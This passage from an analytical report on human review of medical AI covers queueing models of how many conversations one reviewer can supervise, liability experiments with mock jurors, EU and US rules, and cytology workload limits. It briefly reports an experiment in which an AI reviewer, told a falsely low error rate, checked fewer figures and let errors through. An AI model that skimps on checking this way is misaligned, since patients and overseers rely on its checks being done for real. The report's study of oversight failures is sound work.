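If the AI were wrong 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, every error figure in the table would be a tenth as large, and about as many errors would get through at 5,000 decisions as now do at 1,000. The 90% ceiling has the most effect at low volumes, where the reviewer has plenty of time. It is probably too high, since clinicians in the trials caught at most three fifths of wrong outputs.

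The curve also assumes that even a two-second look has some chance of catching an error. If the chart takes 40 seconds to open and nothing in the draft itself looks wrong, a reviewer who spends 28.8 seconds on each of 1,000 drafts catches nothing. Spending 80 seconds on each of 360 drafts and ignoring the other 640 would catch more, but still only about two of the ten errors.

Reviewers don't divide their time equally either. In four studies of people reading sets of X-rays, mammograms or CT scans, the time per case fell by 9% to 23% over the session, according to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*. If reviewers average 28.8 seconds per draft, the drafts at the end of the queue may therefore get less.

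The model assumes that reviewers use all the time they have, so trust in the tool would make the results worse. A physician with 100 drafts could spend 288 seconds on each, but might spend only 20 if the tool has been reliable for months. The chance of catching an error would then be 44% instead of 90%, and more than five times as many errors would escape. Lijo tested a similar effect on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the truth. The experiment involved no people, but checking less because errors seem rare doesn't depend on human fatigue.

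### How many conversations can one person supervise?

The escaped-error model fits an inbox, where drafts wait until someone reviews them. A live conversation between an AI and a patient continues while the reviewer is busy elsewhere, so the delay before the reviewer steps in matters too. Engineers have studied this problem with robots and drones.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put it back on track. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use that title's term for the number of robots one person can operate. In its simplest form:

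fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose an AI conversation runs for nine minutes on average before it needs a reviewer, who then spends one minute on it. The fan-out is (9 + 1) ÷ 1, or ten conversations. If each intervention takes three minutes, because the reviewer has to read what the patient wrote and open the chart, the fan-out is four.

One person could manage at most ten conversations, and only if each call for help arrived just as the previous one ended. Real calls overlap, and patients then have to wait. The table below uses a standard queueing model in which the nine minutes and the one minute are averages and the actual times vary at random.

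| Conversations per reviewer | Calls that find the reviewer busy | Average wait before the reviewer responds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 13 seconds |
| 5 | 39% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 78% | 2 minutes |

At five conversations, the reviewer is idle about half the time. This looks inefficient to a manager, but the idle time keeps the wait short. A two-minute wait may be acceptable for a refill request but dangerous for a patient who has just described chest pain.

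Besides the wait for the operator to become free, MIT course slides by Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009) list two other sources of delay from research on drones: the time the operator takes to understand and solve the problem, and the time before the operator responds to a new situation at all. In simulations in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), slowness to respond to new situations cut the number of vehicles one operator could handle by 36% compared with a model that left out waiting, even in a highly automated system where the operator dealt only with exceptions. The same reduction would take the ten conversations down to about six.

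The queueing model also assumes that calls are independent. If a software update makes an AI mishandle questions about a common drug, many conversations may need help in the same few minutes, leaving the reviewer little time for each. A ratio based on an average day gives little protection when this happens. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures to plan for when organizations use many AI agents.

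A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the reviewer will be alerted when a conversation needs help. The Boston physicians in Brodeur and colleagues' study never had to interrupt a chat, so by the formula one of them could have supervised an unlimited number. But each had to read a whole conversation to find out whether to interrupt, so the real fan-out was one. A clinic can increase it by having software send the alerts, as Grow Therapy does, but the patient's safety then depends on how often that software misses an emergency. A reviewer who gets no alerts from 50 conversations can't easily tell whether nothing is wrong or the software has failed.

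### Where the savings come from

A high oversight ratio saves money only if review takes much less time than doing the work. For the ibuprofen reply, suppose opening the chart takes 120 seconds, typing an answer takes 60, and reading an AI draft takes 20. Writing the reply from scratch then takes 180 seconds. A careful reviewer still has to open the chart, so reviewing the draft takes 140 seconds and saves 40. A reviewer who only reads the draft saves 160 seconds, but 120 of those come from skipping the chart.

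In an eight-hour day, the physician could write 160 of these replies alone or carefully review about 205. An employer who wants 1,000 allows less than 29 seconds for each, which is enough time to read the draft but not to open the chart. That staffing plan makes careful review impossible, even if nobody tells the physician to stop checking. If careful review took 180 seconds, as long as writing a reply, the AI would save time only if the physician reviewed less carefully or left some replies unreviewed.

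The study behind Burdick's remarks about editing is the largest so far of AI replies to patients' messages. According to Dartmouth, the researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a large rural health system. They measured how well AI drafts matched what clinicians wrote, and used the amount of editing as their measure of workload. They left measuring how long the editing took to future work, so the study supports the finding that drafts often need substantial changes, but not an estimate of the time saved or lost.

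How much a physician edits a draft can also be a misleading measure of how much they thought about it. In the study, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The question takes a few seconds to type, but the physician had to think about the patient rather than the draft to come up with it.

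When the Dartmouth researchers adapted the AI to how individual physicians write, the amount of editing its drafts needed fell by 26%. Burdick guesses that the benefit becomes substantial only when physicians edit less than 30% of the text. But even if every draft were perfect, a physician who still opened the chart to check each one would save only the typing.

Lijo makes the same argument about professional work in general, using GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on tasks from many occupations. OpenAI's announcement said that leading models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. If an expert has to review every output, review time alone limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times. Adding the time to redo failed outputs lowers the speedup to between 1.12 and 1.39 times, according to OpenAI's own paper. Newer models have overtaken GPT-5 and fail less often, but greater accuracy doesn't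 raise the 3.6 limit if experts still take the same time to review each output.

Reviewers will probably spend less time on each draft as the AI improves, and in Lijo's model this cancels the safety gain from the better AI. A sensible reviewer keeps checking a draft until the remaining chance of an undiscovered error is too small to justify another minute. That stopping point depends on how much harm an error does and how quickly checking finds one, but not on how accurate the AI is. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it escapes. The reviewer should stop when the chance of a remaining error reaches about 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes of checking with an AI that is wrong in 10% of drafts, and about four with one that is wrong in 2%. About 0.85% of drafts go out with an error in both cases, so the better AI only saves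 eight minutes of review per draft.

This result assumes a reviewer who knows the AI's real error rate and gives full weight to patient harm, which few physicians could do. It also holds only while the AI's error rate is at least 0.85%. Below that, the reviewer stops checking and further improvements reach patients. Above it, quicker checking would help more than a more accurate AI. If linking each statement in a draft to the lab result behind it halved the five minutes needed to find an error, the share of drafts sent with errors would also halve, to about 0.42%.

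## How do law and liability shape what the reviewer does?

The main rules on human oversight of medical AI in the EU and the US mostly call for a qualified person who is able to disagree with the AI. None of them limits how many AI decisions an employer can give one reviewer or sets a minimum review time. Liability affects how willing the reviewer is to disagree. In experiments, mock jurors blamed a doctor who wrongly overruled an AI more than a doctor who made the same mistake without one.

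### What the rules require

The EU AI Act has the most detailed requirements, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in a medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale, which is true of the vast majority.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them "to remain aware of" automation bias. Awareness is probably a weak remedy, since flawed advice seems to have misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial. The article also sets no test of whether oversight is effective, such as a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

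Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires hospitals and other organizations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support", but leaves them free to organize their own resources. A regulator could argue that support includes enough time to review each decision. The Act does set a minimum number of reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

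These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them in July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. *The EU AI Act* cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for their obligations, which carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

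In the US, the possibility of human review helps decide whether the FDA regulates software. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical advice software from the rules for medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they needn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026, but the condition still applies because it is in the statute. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* quotes FDA guidance that clinicians should be able to "review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment".

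The condition for exemption concerns what the software makes possible, so a product can remain exempt even if a hospital gives each clinician 29 seconds per recommendation. The FDA has considered time pressure in emergencies, reasoning that a clinician who must act at once probably can't review the basis for a recommendation. A long queue can leave just as little time, but the FDA's reasoning depends on how urgently the patient needs care.

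Rules for insurers are more specific about what the reviewer must consider. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an AI tool may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a professional with relevant expertise to review such a denial before the plan issues it. They generally give the plan seven days to decide a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but no rule sets a minimum time for the review.

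A duty to consider the patient's history implies some minimum time. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim would be strong evidence that a reviewer had not met California's standard. An average of 60 seconds would be much harder to challenge, and a regulator would first have to obtain the timing records.

### When a doctor overrules the AI and is wrong

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors. According to Ashoo, its April 2024 policy holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any harm that results. The policy also accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how an AI reached its recommendation. It is a guide to how the boards may treat a complaint, though it isn't law.

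Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* reported in November 2026 that overruling an AI could make a malpractice suit harder for a doctor to win. The main evidence is an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, members of the public acted as jurors and read about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 jurors and lung cancer for 682. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions of the case.

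| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version. When the AI had found it, the share of jurors who sided with the patient was higher than with no AI, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. When the AI had also missed it, the share was close to that with no AI.

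Telling jurors that half of the AI's alarms are false removed the penalty in the bleed case. In the cancer case it lowered the share by about six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance with roughly 136 jurors in each group. This defense also requires a measured error rate, and a hospital that has never audited its AI would have no local figure to give the court.

The same group then tested whether a more careful procedure protects the radiologist, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes. They gave 282 mock jurors the brain-bleed case, with an AI that had correctly flagged the scan. The radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%)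 sided with the patient after the single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after the double reading.

Reading a scan twice, before and after seeing the AI's answer, takes time that a reviewer with a long queue doesn't have. It may also do more to protect the radiologist from liability than to protect the patient from errors. In Schlicker's experiment with heart sounds, people who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's showed no sign of catching more of its mistakes.

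These jurors answered individually, without deliberating or hearing rival experts, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a real jury would do. The differences between versions are more informative, and they matter even though most malpractice cases settle, because each side bargains with a likely verdict in mind.

### Does it pay to follow the AI?

Suppose a reviewer has to accept or reject an AI's reading of a scan without time to look further. In the brain-bleed case, 50% of jurors blamed a radiologist who was wrong along with the AI, and 73% blamed one who was wrong after overruling it. If p is the chance that the AI is wrong, and both kinds of mistake are equally likely to end in court, then:

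risk from accepting = p × 0.50

risk from rejecting = (1 − p) × 0.73

Accepting and rejecting the AI's reading carry equal legal risk when the AI is about 59% likely to be wrong. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a reading do equal harm, a reviewer who thinks the AI is 55% likely to be wrong should reject its reading for the patient's sake, but is legally safer accepting it.

Most decisions fall well outside that narrow range. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, a reviewer who hasn't opened the chart will approve almost everything, even if juries treat both mistakes alike. The jury penalty matters most to a reviewer who has opened the chart and doubts the AI.

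Rejecting the AI's output also takes more work than accepting it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI flags it as highly suspicious. To overrule the AI, the endocrinologist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI proves right, the endocrinologist may be liable for delaying cancer treatment. Ordering the biopsy is easier to defend, though the patient probably doesn't need it.

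Some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, which gives a patient's lawyer a record of any warning the doctor rejected. The paper also cites a survey in which 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Bernstein worries that doctors will respond by ordering extra scans. If a doctor orders tests after every AI alarm and half the alarms are false, half the patients sent for tests will be healthy.

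Experiments on cancer treatment also suggest that agreeing with an AI offers some protection. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose was after it had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor had either followed the advice or given the other dose. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the US and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

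The table rearranges their results by the dose the doctor gave, which separates the effect of the AI's agreement from the effect of the dose.

| Who judged, and when | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
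| German public, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's agreement added about 1.2 points in 2020 but only 0.4 in 2023. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became common. The drop is only weak evidence against their prediction, because the two surveys recruited people through different companies. German physicians gave the AI's agreement the most weight when the dose was nonstandard. This suggests that replacing juries with medical experts wouldn't remove the incentive, although the physicians came from academic hospitals and may not resemble the experts whom courts appoint.

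The legal incentive could still grow if courts come to expect doctors to consult AI. In *Beyond Automation*, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) propose the term "professional exigibility" for the question of when an AI capability is established enough for patients and courts to expect its use.

Tobia's and Tacconelli's teams both present their results as reassuring for hospitals that want doctors to use AI. The same results are a problem for oversight, because the reviewer's job is to disagree when the AI is wrong. Agreeing with the AI also gives a physician less legal protection when its advice departs from normal practice. Telling a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen is not standard care, so a physician who approves that draft shouldn't count on the AI's agreement as a defense. But a hurried physician who hasn't opened the chart won't see the warfarin, and the draft will look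 like a routine answer about a sore knee.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude. Much of the blame fell on the pilots.

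A reviewer of AI drafts can be in a similar position, depending on the workload. A physician who reviews 100 drafts a day has real control and can fairly be asked why they didn't open a chart. A physician who reviews 1,000 can't open every chart but still approves each draft under their own name, even though the employer set the workload.

Contracts can make this worse. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow that reasoning, a promise of human review could protect the developer whether or not the review works. However, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that AI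 companies are responsible for what their systems do.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants the law to move liability away from doctors. In November 2026 it called for legislation to protect physicians who used an AI product as intended if it injures a patient. It wants developers to carry liability insurance, and wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harm from tools they require doctors to use. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that it also objects to indemnification clauses, which can make a vendor's customer pay for legal claims. The protection for physicians who use a product as intended may be narrow. If the product's instructions require the doctor to verify every output, its developer could argue that a doctor who missed an error wasn't using it as intended.

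A shield could also weaken the physician's reason to check. In the earlier ibuprofen example, a $5 check prevented $14 of harm, but the physician bore only a tenth of that harm, and a shield would lower that share further. If the hospital had to pay for even half of the harm, each check would save it $7 for $5 of staff time, so it would have a reason to give reviewers fewer drafts. Liability for this kind of error would therefore probably do more good if it fell on whoever sets the oversight ratio. A developer can improve the drafts but can't decide how many a clinic gives each physician.

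### Who should answer for an AI's mistakes?

Radiologists are divided over legal responsibility when an AI causes harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a clinician in the loop moves final responsibility for the software's safety from developers to doctors. This arrangement assumes that doctors who are already short of time can treat patients and also catch the errors of complex software.

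Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that regulators and hospitals both leave part of the job to the clinician, who often lacks the time and knowledge to do it, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review. Clinicians also can't detect some faults by looking at a single case. Price cites an AI that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings.

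For now, Price wants clinicians to have limited, clearly defined roles with proper training and support. In the long run, Price wants regulators to test whether AI is safe with little or no clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of its work. Utah's waiver of prescribing rules for AI refills is a small step in that direction.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, is more worried that oversight rules give agencies cover for using flawed algorithms. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. Green would make agencies show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many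 people see human oversight as "a panacea".

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes a 2026 commentary in which two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, defend the clinician's responsibility. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment means deciding which risks a particular patient should take, and they argue that a person has to answer for that choice. They require that the clinician "still reasons about the decision and holds a stake in its outcome". A physician who approves a draft in two seconds hasn't reasoned about the decision, so their argument doesn't support rubber-stamping. Requiring a stake fits awkwardly with a broad liability shield, though the stake needn't be legal, and they also mention the doctor who expects to see the patient again.

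None of these writers claims that a hurried sign-off makes an AI safe, but they disagree about what should happen when review fails. Suppose a clinic finds that its reviewers catch only a third of an AI's harmful errors. Green's argument implies that the clinic shouldn't use the AI until it has evidence that the safeguards work. Price would want to know how safe the AI is without the reviewers, and might allow it to work alone if it did well enough. Parsons and Rodman would keep a clinician responsible for treatment decisions no matter how accurate the AI became, which would require giving that clinician time to think.

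A trial could help decide between Green and Price by comparing patients' outcomes with the AI alone, with the AI and a reviewer at a realistic workload, and with a clinician alone. It would do less to settle Parsons and Rodman's claim. A patient on warfarin whose knee hurts too much to walk may want to discuss how much risk of bleeding is worth taking for relief, and no one can decide that by comparing error rates.

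## What workload limits does medicine already set for people who check?

US regulations allow a cytotechnologist, the laboratory worker who searches Pap tests for abnormal cells, to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Medicare has a looser limit for anesthesiologists, and California sets a maximum number of patients per nurse. None of these limits was written for AI, but since 2003 many cytotechnologists have worked with a machine that selects which parts of a slide they look at.

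### The 100-slide limit

A Pap test checks cells from the cervix for changes that could lead to cancer. A slide can hold tens of thousands of cells, of which only a few may be abnormal. Most people tested are healthy, so most slides are negative, and a cytotechnologist who called every slide negative without looking would usually be right. Missed abnormalities are also hard to discover, because a pathologist reviews every slide that the cytotechnologist calls abnormal, but most negative results go out without a second review.

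In November 1987 a *Wall Street Journal* headline described "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that before 1988 some cytotechnologists were paid by the case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Screening 200 slides in an eight-hour day leaves 144 seconds for each. In 1988 Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA).

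The regulation that sets the limit is 42 CFR 493.1274. Its current text, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, makes 100 slides an "absolute maximum" that covers every laboratory where the person works. The 100 slides must take at least eight hours, and a shorter day lowers the limit in proportion:

maximum slides = hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8

This is effectively a speed limit of 12.5 slides an hour, or 288 seconds per slide. The physician with 100 draft replies would have the same average time for each reply in an eight-hour day. Robert Bredt, a laboratory director and inspector whom Paxton interviewed, points out that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the rule by screening it in four minutes.

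The laboratory's technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, must also set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist and reassess it at least every six months. The supervisor bases it on how often rechecks confirm the person's negative results and how often the supervisor agrees with the abnormal ones. In 2010 Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had a personal limit of 100, so this part of the rule seems to have had little effect.

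A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist must recheck at least 10% of the Pap tests called negative before the laboratory reports those results. The sample has to include random cases as well as patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

Suppose a cytotechnologist screens 1,000 slides, of which 50 are abnormal, and misses ten of the abnormal ones. The other 40 go to a pathologist, which leaves 960 slides marked negative. A random 10% of those is 96 slides, which will contain one of the ten missed cases on average. The recheck therefore leaves about nine undetected, although choosing slides from high-risk patients improves it. The recheck is more useful for estimating how often the cytotechnologist misses an abnormal slide, provided the supervisor combines results from enough slides. When a patient turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also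 reexamine that patient's negative slides from the previous five years, which can reveal older mistakes.

Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired the College of American Pathologists' cytopathology committee, told Paxton that workload limits were one of the key reasons Pap testing had improved since 1988. That is an expert's opinion, and other reforms began at about the same time. Moriarty also said the original limits were "just decided upon without any scientific backing".

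### A machine that chooses where to look

In 2003 the FDA approved the ThinPrep imaging system, which scans each slide and selects 22 small areas, called fields of view, for the cytotechnologist to examine. A rival system, FocalPoint GS, selects ten. If every field looks normal, the cytotechnologist reports the slide as negative without seeing the rest of it. Otherwise, they must review the whole slide. The workload limit for these systems is probably the closest existing example of a legal limit on how much machine-selected material a person may review.

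The FDA allowed up to 200 slides a day with ThinPrep and 170 with FocalPoint, but the instructions didn't explain how to count a slide that needed both kinds of review. Laboratories and inspectors counted differently until the FDA clarified the matter in July 2010:

| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts toward the limit of 100 as |
|---|---|
| Selected fields only | 0.5 slides |
| Whole slide only | 1 slide |
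| Selected fields, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides |

A cytotechnologist who finds nothing suspicious can therefore examine 200 slides a day, the same pace as in the Pap mills, though with much less to look at on each slide. If 20% of slides need a full review, the average slide counts as 0.7 and the limit is about 143. If only 3% do, the limit is about 189. These weights are reasonable rough estimates of the time needed, but they also allow a cytotechnologist who finds fewer slides suspicious to examine more slides.

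Elsheikh (2015) summarizes the literature to explain why the American Society of Cytopathology wanted lower workloads. The lowest full-review rate in that literature is 3%. The trials behind the FDA's limits timed the screening but left out the time for reading a patient's history and entering results. They also calculated daily speeds from hourly ones, and no cytotechnologist in them worked a full day at the highest speeds.

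Andrew Renshaw and colleagues later reviewed the studies that compared ThinPrep with ordinary screening, counting every slide as one. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, the machine helped cytotechnologists find more of the serious abnormalities that can precede cancer. Above 103, that benefit disappeared.

In two further studies, one for each system, three cytotechnologists per study were asked to increase their speed in stages. As they passed 100 slides a day, they spent less time on each field, reviewed fewer slides in full and missed a larger share of the abnormal ones. In the ThinPrep study, they also called fewer slides mildly atypical, but a larger share of the patients they did flag tested positive for HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. Elsheikh takes this to mean they had raised their threshold for calling a slide abnormal.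 Six people is a small sample, but older laboratory data showed a similar pattern.

In most of the missed cases in those older data, the machine had selected at least one field with abnormal cells, but the cytotechnologist still called the slide negative.

The society published its recommendations in 2011, and CAP Today reproduces several of them. Cytotechnologists should spend no more than seven hours a day on Pap tests, and a laboratory's average should not exceed 70 slides as the FDA counts them. With a 20% rate of full review, that comes to 100 actual slides instead of 143. Laboratories should fully review at least 15% of machine-read slides, or twice their rate of abnormal results if that is higher.

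Not everyone thought a lower limit would solve the problem. Roberson (2012), presenting for a cytotechnologists' society, told a federal advisory committee that the 100-slide rule predated automated screening and asked for flexibility as technology changed. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told the same committee that almost any lower limit would be an improvement, but that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient".

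The federal maximum is still 100, and at least one stricter state may raise its own limit to match. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising the state's limit for Pap tests from 80 to 100. A laboratory director can currently allow up to 96 for someone who reads only Pap tests and has a documented record of accuracy. The proposal would remove that exception because the new general limit would be higher.

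### Anesthesiologists and nurses

An anesthesiologist can oversee several operations at once while a nurse anesthetist or a trainee stays with each patient. Medicare pays for this "medical direction" of up to four operations at a time, under a regulation that FindLaw reproduces. The anesthesiologist must examine each patient beforehand, prescribe the anesthesia plan and take part in the most demanding steps. Those steps include putting the patient under anesthesia and waking them, according to *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, a guide from the Medicare contractor Noridian.

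The four-room limit is a condition of Medicare payment, so covering a fifth room isn't illegal. Medicare gives anesthesiologists a financial reason to cover all four. For each operation where they direct the anesthesia, it bases their payment on 50% of the fee for giving the anesthesia alone. If the operations are alike, covering two rooms pays the same as handling one operation alone, and covering four pays twice as much.

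In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, Burns and colleagues (2022) studied patient outcomes within this limit. They used records of major surgery at 23 US hospitals from 2010 to 2017 and matched patients so that the groups were similar in health, type of operation and hospital. They then counted how many patients died within 30 days or had a major complication.

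| Operations the anesthesiologist covered at once, on average | Patients | Died or had a major complication |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is about seven patients in every 1,000. It is very unlikely to be due to chance, but staffing may not be the cause, because matching can only balance what the records contain. Hospitals may stretch their anesthesiologists most on days when they are also short of nurses, which would exaggerate the effect. They may also stretch them mainly when patients look healthier than their records suggest, which would hide some of the effect.

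The risk was already higher at three rooms, so if the staffing did cause the difference, staying below four does not make patients safe. The effect might also be larger for AI, because every patient in the study had a trained person in the room throughout, while a patient chatting with an AI may have nobody else paying attention.

Similar evidence exists for nurses. *Registered nurse, healthcare support worker, medical staffing levels and mortality* compared wards at 31 English hospital trusts, the organizations that run public hospitals there. On medical wards, trusts with six or fewer patients per nurse had 11% lower mortality than trusts with ten or more, after adjustment for other staff and the type of hospital. The estimate for surgical wards was also 11%, but it could easily be due to chance. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*,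 warn that studies of a single profession may overestimate its effect, although the 31-trust study adjusted for doctors and support workers.

California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on medical and surgical wards. Nurses do far more than check, so these ratios are a weaker precedent for AI review than the cytology rules.

### What could carry over to AI review

Under a limit of 100 decisions a day, the 300,000 claims that Cigna's doctors denied through PxDx in two months would have taken 3,000 working days, which is two months of full-time work for about 75 doctors. In an eight-hour day, a doctor would have had 288 seconds for each decision, which costs $12 at $150 an hour. That is well below the $135 or so that Cigna expected to save on each nerve test, so even a limit this strict wouldn't have made every denial unprofitable.

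The rule for shorter days would matter a lot in clinics, because few physicians spend eight hours on their inbox. A physician with two hours a day for messages could review up to 25 drafts instead of 100. Without the rule, an employer could give that physician 100 drafts to clear between visits and stay within the limit.

New York's rule is a better model for personal limits than the federal one. In New York, a cytotechnologist starts with a limit of 80 and can get a higher one by showing accuracy, whereas under the federal rule nearly everyone seems to start at the maximum and stay there. New York also requires an assessment every three months, instead of every six, during a person's first year with a screening machine. A clinic could likewise assess its checkers more often after each major update to its AI, since a new version may make different mistakes. The clinic would have to measure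 accuracy with rechecks or seeded errors, not override rates.

The compulsory recheck in cytology covers negative slides because nobody else is likely to look at them again. The equivalent of a negative slide for AI replies is a draft that the reviewer has approved. A second clinician would recheck 10% of approved drafts before they went out, which would add at most ten reviews for every 100 drafts. Bredt notes that pathologists who recheck slides must record that work as part of their own workload. Without such a rule, a clinic could meet the recheck requirement by overloading whoever does the second check.

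The cytopathology society's minimum for full review may be the most useful idea for AI. A clinic could require physicians to open the chart for at least 15% of drafts, including drafts that look fine. Cytotechnologists choose which slides to review in full, but random selection would work better for AI drafts because it would show physicians a fair sample of the tool's errors, which might prevent false confidence.

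### Objections to a numerical limit

A maximum can turn into a target. The CLIA regulation explicitly forbids this, but Elsheikh describes laboratories that set "productivity expectations" instead, which are usually legal because they apply to individuals and require no minimum number of slides. Moriarty had heard rumors of employers telling staff to finish 200 machine-read slides before going home, but knew of nobody who did this. An employer whose reviewers now check 60 drafts a day might well raise that to 100 if the law implied that 100 was safe. Those reviewers' patients would be worse off, but patients whose reviewer now has 1,000 drafts would gain far more. A properly enforced personal limit would also protect the patients of reviewers who now check 60.

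Decisions also vary in difficulty, which a single limit doesn't account for. Moriarty complained that CLIA "dumped everything in one bucket", although some kinds of slide take much less time than others. The FDA's weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 show that a limit can allow for this, but settling how to count took seven years from the first machine's approval. AI review would need more categories, because checking a reply about ibuprofen is very different from checking one about clinic hours. A speed limit for each category would probably be easier to defend than one daily total.

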